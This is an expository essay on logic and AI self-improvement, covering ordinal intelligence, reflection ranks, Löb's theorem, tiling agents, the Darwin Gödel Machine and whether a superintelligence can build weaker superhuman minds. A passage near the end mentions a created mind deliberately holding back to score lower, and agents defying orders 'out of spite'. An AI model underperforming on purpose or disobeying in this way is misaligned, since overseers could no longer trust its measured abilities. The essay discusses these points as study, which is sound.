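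Finite chains exist, so the theorem is not empty. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) describes results from his dissertation about populations of machines. For any well-founded partial order of the whole numbers that a program can list, there are machines, one for each number, that all know the exact codes of all the machines, while each one knows the truthfulness of every machine below it. A maker and its creation can therefore know each other's exact code. If the order is not well-founded, no such machines exist that also know some basic facts about ordinals.

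### Copies and self-knowledge

An agent that builds an exact copy of itself is not a counterexample to the theorem, even though the copy would have the same ordinal intelligence as its maker. It seems that an agent could easily build such a copy, since a program can print its own code. But the theorem applies only if the maker totally endorses the copy, and then it would totally endorse itself. The logician William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that a truthful agent can't do that if some program could list everything it knows, because such an agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

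A sentence that refers to itself helps explain why. Suppose that an agent knows only truths and that program 57 lists exactly what it knows. Consider the sentence "Program 57 never lists this sentence." If the agent knew this sentence, program 57 would list it, making it false. So the agent doesn't know the sentence, and the sentence is true. But if the agent knew that it was truthful and that program 57 listed its knowledge, it could follow the same reasoning and come to know the sentence, which is a contradiction.

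An agent can have either kind of self-knowledge without the other. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. It could print a copy of itself but couldn't know that the copy was truthful.

An agent that knows its own truthfulness can still know something about its code. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) separates three claims about an idealized human mind:

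- Some machine lists exactly what the mind knows.
- The mind knows that some machine does this.
- There is a particular machine that the mind knows to do this.

Reinhardt's theorem shows that a mind that knows it is truthful cannot know which machine it is. He conjectured that such a mind could still know that it is a machine, and Timothy Carlson later proved him right. Carlson's proof relied on sophisticated results about the structure of the ordinals, as Alexander (2013) explains in *Fast-collapsing theories*.

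### Reflection ranks

Logicians have proved similar results about theories, which are sets of axioms together with everything that follows from them. In these results, proving takes the place of knowing. For example, one theory can prove that another is consistent, which means that no contradiction follows from its axioms. It can also prove that the other theory is sound for statements of a certain kind, which means that all its theorems of that kind are true.

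*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) considers Π¹₁ statements, which begin "for every set of whole numbers" and then make a claim about that set that otherwise refers only to whole numbers. These include the claims that matter in Alexander's proof, because a program has an ordinal value if no endless sequence starts with that program and continues with each program printing the next, and a set of numbers can represent such a sequence. An agent that endorses everything another agent knows about ordinals therefore endorses Π¹₁ statements.

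Pakhomov and Walsh start from the theory ACA₀, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They rank one theory above another if the first proves that the second is Π¹₁-sound. Their main theorem is that Π¹₁-sound theories that include ACA₀ cannot form an endless descending sequence in this order.

The proof starts from the assumption that there is such a sequence, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Let D be the statement that one exists. If we remove T₀, the remaining theories still form an endless sequence in which each proves the next one sound. This statement is true, and because T₀ is sound, adding it to T₀ doesn't produce a contradiction. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound. Together with the added statement, this implies D, with T₁ as the first theory in the sequence. So adding D to ACA₀ doesn't produce a contradiction either.

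This argument uses only D and the axioms of ACA₀, so the theory that combines them proves its own consistency. No consistent theory of this kind can do that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the combined theory is inconsistent, D is false, and there is no such sequence.

Alexander proves his result by assigning each agent an ordinal and using the fact that ordinals can't descend forever. He stresses that his proof doesn't depend on Gödel's method of self-reference. Pakhomov and Walsh instead use Gödel's theorem to prove that there is no endless descent, and assign ordinals afterwards. Both methods lead to the same pattern, which is reassuring, although the two theorems are about different things.

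Pakhomov and Walsh assign a theory an ordinal called its reflection rank, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the theories below it. ACA₀ has rank 0. Adding to ACA₀ the statement that it is Π¹₁-sound gives a theory of rank 1, and adding the statement that this new theory is Π¹₁-sound gives one of rank 2.

Logicians already had another way to measure a theory: its proof-theoretic ordinal, the limit of the orderings that it can prove to be well-founded. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) gives the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic proves that every ordinal below ε₀ is well-founded but can't prove this for ε₀, so its proof-theoretic ordinal is ε₀. Alexander notes that his measure of agents resembles this one.

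Pakhomov and Walsh prove that the two measures are closely related. ACA₀ has rank 0 and proof-theoretic ordinal ε₀. The theory of rank 1 described above has proof-theoretic ordinal ε₁, the next ordinal after ε₀ that equals ω raised to its own power. For Π¹₁-sound theories that include a somewhat stronger base than ACA₀, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. This result supports Alexander's approach better than his analogy with IQ does, because it closely ties the ability to handle ordinals to the ability to verify other systems.

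The higher of two ranked theories doesn't always prove the lower one sound, because the lower theory may have a true axiom that the higher one can't prove. So reflection ranks, like ordinal intelligence, put items in a single order even though the underlying relation leaves many pairs incomparable.

### Endless chains with weaker guarantees

Endless chains become possible if each theory proves less about the next. The logicians Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found a sequence of sound theories, each proving that the next is consistent. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives a version that is easy to describe. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom: if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction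 from ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular *n*, a mechanical check can determine whether it encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, the answer is always no. So T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proves that T₂ is consistent, and so on forever.

It remains to show that these theories are themselves consistent. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent and the first proof of a contradiction were number 1,000. The extra axiom of T₁₀₀₀ would then have no effect, so T₁₀₀₀ would be equivalent to Peano arithmetic. T₉₉₉ would add only the consistency of Peano arithmetic, T₉₉₈ would add the consistency of T₉₉₉, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all theories built this way are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

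Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this and would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The other theories are then consistent as well, because a consistent theory of this kind can't prove that an inconsistent one is consistent.

The proof-theoretic ordinals in this chain can never rise, because each theory proves everything that the next one does. They can't fall forever, so from some point on they stay the same. Each theory still proves its successor's consistency, which the successor itself can't prove. Therefore, one system can prove that another is consistent without having a higher ordinal, and scores based on ordinals can miss real differences in what two theories prove.

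Fallenstein's note was about AI systems that build their own successors. Proving that a successor is consistent is enough for some goals, such as "do not destroy the world", if a simple calculation can check whether the world still exists at any given time. An agent with such a goal could approve an endless line of successors without their mathematical strength, as measured by ordinals, falling to zero.

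Pakhomov and Walsh's results give most of the answer to how strong a guarantee must be to rule out endless chains. In the table, each theory must meet the same standard that it proves the next one meets.

| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an endless chain? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes |
| Its theorems of the form "for every number there is a number such that …" are true | Yes |
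| Its theorems of the form "for every number there is a number such that for every number …" are true | Not one that a program can list |
| Its Π¹₁ theorems are true | No |

Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, examine the third row in more detail and show that endless chains do exist there if we allow sequences that no program can generate. In these chains, each theory refers to the next by a definition of the whole sequence, and it may be unable to prove which program lists the next theory's axioms. Such a theory resembles a maker that knows its creation is sound but doesn't know the creation's code.

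Alexander was aware of endless chains, and says that they work only in weaker languages than the ones his agents understand. He is right about chains in which each agent vouches for everything the next one knows about ordinals. But whether an endless chain is possible depends on how strong the guarantee is, and a richer language doesn't rule one out by itself, because each theory in the chain can still prove only that the next is consistent.

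The known endless chains also rely on artificial theories like Fallenstein's. The theories that mathematicians use seem to fall into a well-founded order even when we rank them by consistency alone. Łełyk and Walsh doubt that anyone could build an endless chain from natural theories. Nobody has a precise definition of "natural", so the pattern is an observation rather than a theorem. It is hard to say whether AI systems would resemble the natural theories or the artificial ones, especially if their designers wanted an endless chain.

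The truth of the theories matters as well as the strength of the guarantee. Albert Visser constructed an endless chain of consistent theories in which each one proves, statement by statement, that whatever the next one proves about numbers is true, but according to Łełyk and Walsh, these theories also prove some false statements about numbers. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a more general theorem. If each theory in an endless series includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then none of them correctly describes the ordinary whole numbers. An endless line of makers could therefore each be certain that its creation is right about numbers, but only if every maker were partly wrong about them.

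The same difficulty affects agents that act only on what they can prove. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building successors very similar to themselves. If an agent must first prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, it can't approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, because no consistent theory of this kind proves its own soundness. It has to choose a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor has to choose a still weaker one. The paper calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

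People rarely demand proof before they trust someone, and an AI system might not either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their own properties over time. Alexander's theorem has the same limitation, because the maker must know for certain that its creation is truthful. A maker that is 99% sure has not totally endorsed its creation, so the theorem gives no reason to think the maker ranks higher.

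## How a maker can build something stronger than itself

A maker can build a stronger mind without being able to prove that it is sound. The maker theorem applies only to makers that know their creation's code and also know that the creation is truthful, and most ways of building things don't require knowing both.

The simplest example is a program that prints every possible program. It prints all the strings one symbol long, then all those two symbols long, and so on. If a program can run a given mind, it will eventually appear on the list. A few lines of code can therefore produce every computable mind, including any that far surpass humans. But the printing program can't separate these minds from the rest of its output. If programs consist of 0s and 1s, a program 1,000 digits long comes after more than 10³⁰⁰ other strings.

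Kelly argues on The Technium that a frog's mind could not invent a greater one, and that it is an act of faith to believe every possible mind can be reached from ours. The printing program has less of a mind than a frog, yet it eventually prints the program for every computable mind. So if building better minds requires a critical level of intelligence, that intelligence must be needed to find the good designs, since producing them takes almost none.

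In a second example, the maker knows every line of code in the agent it builds. Suppose that agent A proves all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. A writes agent B, which has the same axioms and one more: that Peano arithmetic is consistent. B proves everything A proves, and also the new axiom. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A can't prove that axiom.

A could just as easily write agent C, whose extra axiom is that Peano arithmetic is *in*consistent. No contradiction follows from C's axioms either, although the extra one is false. A can't prove or refute either addition, so its own axioms give it no way to choose between B and C.

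A and B have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, because adding a consistency statement doesn't raise it. A could build a creation with a higher ordinal by adding the axiom that ε₀ is well-founded, which is true but which A can't prove. The creation would then outrank A, which knows the creation's code but doesn't know that the creation is truthful.

Such steps can continue forever. Suppose each machine copies its axioms into a new machine, adds the statement that those axioms are consistent, and instructs it to do the same. If the first machine has the axioms of Peano arithmetic, every later machine can prove more than its maker. The usual reference for machines whose descendants can prove more than they can is the logician John Myhill's *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964). Von Neumann had similar hopes for physical machines. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted them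 to reproduce and also do useful work, which could become more complex as they evolved.

No machine in the arithmetical line can prove that its child is consistent. The line also doesn't surpass every mind, because an agent that starts with all the added axioms can prove everything that any machine in the line can prove, and more. Each generation applies the same rule and needs no new idea, so by Alexander's own account of intelligence, which stresses inventing new techniques, the later machines may be no cleverer than the first.

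### Search and selection

A maker can use search if it can recognize a better mind more easily than it can design one. Programmers can count a chess program's wins even if they don't understand its moves. If one random change in 1,000 improves a program, a maker that tries 5,000 changes has a better than 99% chance of trying at least one improvement, even if it can't predict which changes will help.

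AI researchers have considered both proof and testing as ways for a program to choose changes to itself. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, replaces its own program only after it proves that the replacement is better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that one part of the machine searches for the proof while another handles ordinary decisions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a practical system that uses tests instead, on the grounds that proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice".

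The system begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, and that agent rewrites its own code to produce a new version.
2. The new version attempts a set of programming problems.
3. If the new version works, it joins the archive, where later rounds can build on it.

The archive matters because a change that brings no immediate gain may make a later gain possible. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and added a step to check their edits. They also began writing several solutions and choosing the best, and keeping a record of failed attempts. Their score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming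 languages.

These agents clearly produced descendants that outscored them on the benchmarks. Rewriting an agent is also a programming task, so the later agents were probably better at improving agents too, although the benchmarks don't measure this directly. But the language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from using it better and don't show that an agent can build a better model. People also chose the benchmarks and designed the search.

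### Learning from data and self-play

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, is an older example of a creation that far surpassed its makers. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but no human games to learn from. It used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win, and it looked ahead before choosing each move.

Looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion, so AlphaZero played against itself and trained the network to predict the moves its search had chosen and the winner of each game. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

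Kelly asks where a creation's extra intelligence could come from. He considers two answers, that it comes from nothing or from some greater intelligence behind the universe, and finds neither satisfactory. AlphaZero suggests a more ordinary source, the results of games. Its programmers didn't know which moves were good, but the rules determined who won, so millions of games supplied information that no programmer had. This works well in games because the result is never in doubt. It is harder to apply to tasks such as giving wise advice, where nobody can score the result as reliably.

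A learner can also surpass the people who supply its data. Suppose that three teachers each answer two thirds of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 8/27, and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so a learner that always gives the majority answer is right 20/27 of the time, or about 74%, and beats every teacher. If the teachers all make the same mistakes, the learner gains nothing from combining their answers.

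### Why holding every weight isn't enough

Developers who have all of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, can copy the network and run it on any input. They seem to know its code as well as any maker could, but the maker theorem also requires them to know that the network is truthful.

Today's language models fail this condition because they sometimes state falsehoods, including mathematical ones. Even if developers trained a network that never made a mathematical mistake, they couldn't confirm this by running it on every question. If a question can be any string of 1,000 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰¹ questions. A proof could cover all of them at once, as with the program that doubles whole numbers. But a programmer writes that program so that it's easy to see why it never prints an odd number. A trained network is harder to prove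 things about, because training adjusts its weights in small steps to improve a score, and nobody picks an individual weight for a reason that a proof could use.

Gödel based his remark about all-knowing creators, which Alexander quotes, on the idea that creatures have only the properties their creator gave them. But a creator can determine something without knowing it. Someone who asks a computer for the first prime number above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ has determined every digit of the answer, but won't know the last one until the computer finishes.

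Unlimited computing power would not always solve the problem. Agent A knew all of B's code and every consequence of its own axioms, but still couldn't prove that B's extra axiom was true. Developers could be in the same position with a network that reasoned from stronger principles than they did. A could write both B and C, and developers could likewise have the weights of both a sound network and a subtly unsound one without being able to prove which was which.

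### Testing instead of proof

Developers who can't prove that a system is reliable can still collect evidence by testing it. If it succeeds at all 3,000 tasks chosen at random from those it will face, they can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than one task in 1,000. This is because a system that failed one in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time.

Testing is less reliable when a search produces many candidates. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 changes are improvements, and that a test passes every improvement but also 1% of the other changes. Then 1,099 changes pass, and 999 of them are not improvements. If a second test has the same error rate but its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 110 changes pass both, including the 100 improvements. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, all 1,099 pass again. KataGo's results against ordinary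 opponents gave no sign that it would lose to the ring attack, however many such games it played.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proof is no more reliable than statistical calculation here, because an agent that proves something about its environment must first make arbitrary assumptions about how likely different environments are. This is a good argument about how a creation will behave in the world. It applies less well to purely mathematical claims, such as that a program always sorts a list correctly, because proving them requires no assumptions about the environment beyond a working computer.

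Small doubts also add up over a chain of creation. If every generation has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that its maker's tests miss, the chance that the whole chain is free of such faults falls below one half after 69 generations. An endless chain would almost certainly contain one. If the risk halves each time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk stays below 2% even if the chain never ends. So an endless chain of makers that rely on tests can have a good chance of success, but only if the tests keep getting more reliable. This may be difficult if each creation is harder to understand than the last.

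### Collaboration between makers

Alexander gets around his theorem by dividing the work. Suppose X writes one part of Y and Z writes the rest, and each keeps its part secret from the other. Neither knows all of Y's code, so the theorem doesn't apply to either. If they trust each other, both can still trust Y. Alexander concludes that Y could be more intelligent than both its makers, but he doesn't give an example.

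Y could outrank at least one of its makers. Suppose X knows its own code but not its own truthfulness. X writes its code into Y, and Z, which knows that X is truthful, writes that fact into Y. Y then has both pieces of knowledge that total endorsement requires. If Y is also truthful, it totally endorses X, so the theorem places Y above X. The secrecy matters because if X learned what Z contributed, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which Reinhardt showed to be impossible.

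If two makers, X and Z, have the same creator, this can limit how intelligent their joint creation, Y, can be. Alexander points out that X and Z might both be creations of a single agent, W, that knows their codes and their truthfulness. If W can work out Y's code and truthfulness from these, then W outranks Y. For example, if W has an ordinal intelligence of ω·2 and X and Z are at ω and ω+5, then Y could be at ω+100, above both its makers, but it could not reach ω·2. Alexander suggests that this might lead to a law that no infinite sequence of agents can have each agent as the only grandparent of the next.

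A similar limit applies to teams. If the members of a team pool everything they know, we can treat the team as one agent. If that agent knows the creation's whole code and knows that the creation is truthful, the creation must rank below the team, although it may rank above every member. Any gap in the team's knowledge of the code, deliberate or not, avoids the limit. Large software projects have many such gaps, because no programmer reads all the code.

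Alexander also speculates that people who want robust AI systems might build a wide variety of them so that the systems can collaborate on new ones, much as Darwin thought a species' survival depends on interbreeding among many members. People who fear losing control might limit the variety instead. In the extreme case, humanity would build only one AI system, and the theorem would limit how far it could reproduce. Alexander adds that an AI system that believed it was the only entity in the universe would have trouble finding collaborators.

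This advice holds only if a lone maker knows that its creation is truthful. Limiting variety would not prevent a single AI system from building a stronger successor by trial and error, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

### Löb's theorem

A maker that insists on proof has trouble trusting even a creation that reasons exactly as it does. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act only after proving a certain sentence, such as "this action is safe". The machine builds an assistant with the same axioms to look for a proof. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine still can't act, because it knows that the sentence is provable but can't conclude that the sentence is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it knows in advance that every line will be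 correct.

The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning. It might find a short proof that a sentence has a longer proof, one that would take too long to write out. It still can't act on the sentence, even though it has proved that the sentence is provable.

The reason is Löb's theorem. Let S be the machine's axioms and A any sentence. By the theorem, if S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S also proves A. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If S proves this sentence, then A is true."

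1. Suppose that S proves L. A proof can be checked mechanically, so S also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives A. So if S proves L, then S proves A.
2. S can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
3. Now assume that S trusts its own proofs of A, which means that S proves "if S proves A, then A is true".
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "if S proves L, then A is true". This is L itself, so S has proved L.
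5. By step 1, S proves A.

If S trusted its proofs of every sentence, it would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent machine can trust its proofs of a sentence in this sense only if it can already prove that sentence.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that a similar problem affects standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to describe rational agents. These logics become inconsistent if they include self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this while keeping a recognizable account of human knowledge and belief.

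### Approving a successor

The problem is worse if the creation will act for itself. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. In their 2013 paper on such agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a maker to trust its successor without predicting each of its choices. This is reasonable, since a maker would gain little from building a cleverer agent if it had to work out all the agent's decisions beforehand. But the maker must then prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof for a successor with the same axioms, so each successor needs weaker ones.

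For example, let level 0 be Peano arithmetic. Level 1 adds the assumption that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, and so on down to level 0, where the chain ends. Starting at level 1,000 allows 1,000 approved successors. Each could run faster and have better tools than its maker, but would still have to give up some of its maker's axioms.

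One fix is to let the machine act when it proves the required sentence, or proves that the sentence is provable. This solves the assistant problem but leaves other gaps. For example, the machine might prove "either this action is safe, or I can prove that it is safe" without proving either half. If the machine's proofs are reliable, the action is safe, but the machine still can't act.

Weaver closes such gaps with the idea of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In his system, the machine can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it may act on any sentence it has proved assertible. In the example above, both halves of the statement lead to the conclusion that "this action is safe" is assertible, so the machine can act.

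The system avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible sentences are true. It also doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Adding either principle would make the reasoning about assertibility paradoxical. The machine must therefore act on sentences that it can't always prove true. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are sound, no false arithmetical sentence becomes assertible in the system. The machine can't prove that the axioms are sound, so someone else has to vouch for them.

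Weaver's simplest solution is to let successors think but not act, which makes them assistants. If successors do act, the first agent must prove, with a certain number of layers of assertibility, that an action will achieve its goal, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". Each later agent must use one layer fewer than the agent before it. The agents all have the same axioms, and each can approve the next because its own standard is one layer looser than its successor's.

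An ordinary countdown through the whole numbers would eventually end. Weaver therefore gives the numbers of layers names but no definite values, and adds only the axioms that each is one more than the next. These axioms are consistent because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and ordinary values such as 100, 99 and 98 can satisfy any finite set. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two endless sequences of agents whose strength never falls below a chosen level. Weaver calls these clever but nonstandard, admits that his own construction is nonstandard too, and doubts that the problem as stated has a standard solution.

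Löb's theorem is no obstacle for the expected-utility maximizers that Demski and colleagues study. The first kind chooses a complete plan at the outset, with an action for everything it might observe. Suppose the environment rewards only outward behaviour and doesn't, for example, punish an agent for the programming language it uses. Then for any plan that involves self-modification, a plan without it produces the same behaviour and the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, this agent has to make every decision in advance, in one enormous calculation, so it never needs to trust a decision made later.

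The second kind of agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. In one example, an agent must press a red or green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red, even though pressing green both times would pay more. The agent might want to modify itself to avoid such mistakes if it could.

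Demski and colleagues can rule this out only by assuming that the agent has no coordination problems of this kind. They find this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself then depends on an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good. Their theorems also concern agents that have no reason to change themselves, and don't show when an agent should approve a successor that reasons better than it does.

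## Whether a superintelligence could build weaker minds that still exceed humans

A maker that insists on verifying the minds it creates ends up with minds weaker than itself, whether we compare ordinal intelligence or the strength of axioms. But if the maker is far above the best humans, a mind weaker than it could still exceed us. A superintelligence might therefore create many superhuman minds without creating one that surpasses it.

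Suppose that the best human is at level h on some scale and the maker is at a higher level, S. The argument has three premises:

- Some possible minds have levels between h and S.
- The maker can build one of them.
- A mind above h exceeds people at every ability that matters.

### Room between the maker and the best humans

Chess shows that intermediate levels can exist between humans and the strongest machine. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls modern chess engines "decisively superhuman". *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from 19 April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Leela is therefore weaker than Stockfish but stronger than any human player. Engines improve in small steps, so there are many other levels nearby. According to *Chessformer*, Stockfish 17 was about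 46 points stronger than Stockfish 16 after 14 months of work.

A maker that only just exceeds humans might be unable to build a weaker mind that also exceeds them. If levels of intelligence are whole numbers, with humans at h and the maker at h+1, no level lies between them. A superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds humans, but even a large gap in scores doesn't show that any possible mind falls inside it. Perhaps a single discovery about how to think takes a mind directly from h to the superintelligence's level, S.

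A maker that can copy itself could build a weaker mind that still exceeds humans, whether or not intelligence is a single ordering. Suppose it knows a long proof that no human knows, and it deletes the proof from a copy of itself. If the copy can't work the proof out again, it does worse than the maker on questions about the proof and equally well on everything else, so the maker dominates it. The copy still does at least as well as people, who don't know the proof either. This method assumes that the maker can remove one piece of knowledge cleanly, which may be hard in a neural network, where the same weights contribute to many abilities. The copy is also only slightly weaker than the maker.

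Chess programs are easier to weaken by larger amounts, because their strength depends on how far they look ahead. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network using AlphaZero's method and rated its play at different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

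Every row uses the same network, so limiting the search is enough to set a weaker level of play. Whether this produces a weaker mind depends on the measure. Ordinal intelligence allows unlimited time, so a copy that only thinks more slowly would rank equal to its maker.

A copy could also score lower by holding back. Alexander meets a similar problem when he considers applying his measure to real agents. He imagines ordering them to state only facts they know, then cutting off their senses. He writes that some might go silent or state that 1 = 0 out of spite, and his measure covers only those that obey. A maker that wants a weaker creation would have to make sure the creation lacks an ability and isn't just choosing not to use it.

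Exceeding people at every relevant ability is a stricter requirement than being above h. Suppose the best human scores are 90 in mathematics and 65 in writing, held by two different people, and the maker scores 98 and 80. A creation that scores 96 and 62 has a total of 158, which is less than the maker's 178 and more than the two human records combined (155), but the best human writer still writes better than it does. To exceed people at both, the creation must score fewer than 8 points below the maker in mathematics and fewer than 15 below in writing. The more abilities we count, the more likely the maker is to have only a narrow lead in at least one.

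### The master agent and its sub-agents

The argument so far requires only one weaker mind. Alexander's master agent builds an infinite sequence of them, each significantly more intelligent than the last but still less intelligent than the master. Alexander compares this to Plato's Protagoras, who promises a student that he will go home a better man every day. Suppose that both live forever, that the student improves significantly each day, and that the teacher always stays ahead. The student on successive days is then like the successive sub-agents.

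Alexander proves as follows that real-number scores can't represent this pattern if every significant step adds at least some fixed amount r.

1. Suppose that the sub-agents' scores never pass some ceiling. By a basic property of the real numbers, there is then a lowest ceiling, z.
2. Since z − r is lower than z, it isn't a ceiling, so some sub-agent scores above z − r.
3. The next sub-agent scores at least r more, which puts it above z. This contradicts the assumption that z is a ceiling.

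The scores therefore exceed any limit, including the master's score. For example, if r is 1, the master scores 1,000 and the first sub-agent scores 900, then at most 100 sub-agents can score significantly below the master.

Alexander counts a scoring method as accurate only if one agent is significantly less intelligent than another exactly when its score is at least some fixed amount r lower. The proof shows that no real-number score can be accurate for the master and its sub-agents. It uses no facts about intelligence, so it applies to anything ordered in the same way. For example, real numbers couldn't accurately measure beauty if there were an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and one song significantly more beautiful than all of them.

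Ordinals avoid the problem. The lowest ceiling of 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, but no ordinal lies exactly one step below ω, so the second step of the proof fails. The sub-agents can therefore stay at finite numbers with the master at ω. If single steps seem too small to count as significant, the sub-agents could instead be at ω, ω², ω³ and so on, with the master at ω^ω.

Formal Laurent series, which Alexander also discusses, would work in place of ordinals. They extend the real numbers with a quantity ε that is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The sub-agents could have intelligence levels of ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, all below the master's level of 1, because no finite multiple of ε reaches 1.

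His case that intelligence has this structure is modest. In his 2019 paper, he sees no reason why endless significant improvements must eventually pass every agent, at least for idealized agents. In 2020, he adds that other things related to reasoning have this structure. For example, there is an endless sequence of theories, each adding the statement that the previous one is consistent, and a further theory that proves them all consistent. An agent that reasons from this last theory could build a sub-agent for each of the others. This is a concrete version of the story if proving more theorems counts as being significantly more intelligent. But all these theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, so by that standard none of the steps is an improvement.

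Alexander also suggests that this structure might help explain Spearman's law of diminishing returns, since real-number scores for increasingly intelligent minds would have to bunch together. This is weak evidence, because tests that are too easy would produce the same pattern, and the bunching might begin only far above any human. Alexander lists AI among his speculative examples, along with musical beauty and John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures outweigh any quantity of others.

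A more basic objection is that physical agents are finite. A master that can't build a program longer than N bits has fewer than 2^(N+1) programs to choose from, so any series of ever better sub-agents must end, and whole numbers are enough to rank them all. Even a limit of one million bits, about the size of a small photograph, allows more than 10^301,000 programs. Finiteness therefore rules out an endless series, but we can infer little from it about how many useful levels there are. A master whose memory kept growing could continue for longer, but its own intelligence might grow too.

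The intermediate-mind argument still holds despite this objection because it requires only one level, but the master agent gives it little support. Suppose that humans are at ω and the master is at ω·2. The master could build an endless series of sub-agents at 0, 1, 2 and so on, each better than the last, without any of them reaching the human level. On an Archimedean scale, endless significant improvement would take the sub-agents past humans, but also past the master. A master that wants superhuman creations weaker than itself has to aim for the space between humans and itself, because endless improvement alone won't produce them.

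### How many generations stay above human level

The master creates all of its sub-agents itself, so they belong to a single generation. We can also ask how many successive generations could exceed the human level, h, if every mind ranks below its maker.

If levels are whole numbers and the first maker is at h+5, at most four later generations can be above h, at h+4, h+3, h+2 and h+1. If levels are real numbers, the first maker is at S, and each generation drops by at least r, then the nth later generation is at S − nr or lower. It can be above h only if n is less than (S − h)/r. For example, if S − h is 5 and r is 0.3, n must be less than about 16.7, so at most 16 later generations can be above h.

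If there is no minimum drop in intelligence between generations, a chain of minds could continue forever without falling to the human level, h. For example, a chain that starts at h+5 and drops by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on would never go below h+4, because those drops always add up to less than 1. The later generations would be almost identical in level.

Ordinals allow something in between. If the first maker is at h+ω, which is simply ω when h is finite, its first creation must be at h+n or lower for some finite n. The maker can choose n to be as large as it likes, but at most n − 1 further generations can then stay above h. A chain that starts at h+ω·2 allows two such choices. The first creation might be at h+ω+3, and three generations later the chain would reach h+ω, where the maker at that point could choose a new number.

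| Scale | First maker | Most generations above h |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | h+5 | 4 |
| Real numbers with drops of at least 0.3 | h+5 | 16 |
| Real numbers with no minimum drop | h+5 | No limit |
| Ordinals | h+ω | Always finite, but with no limit fixed in advance |

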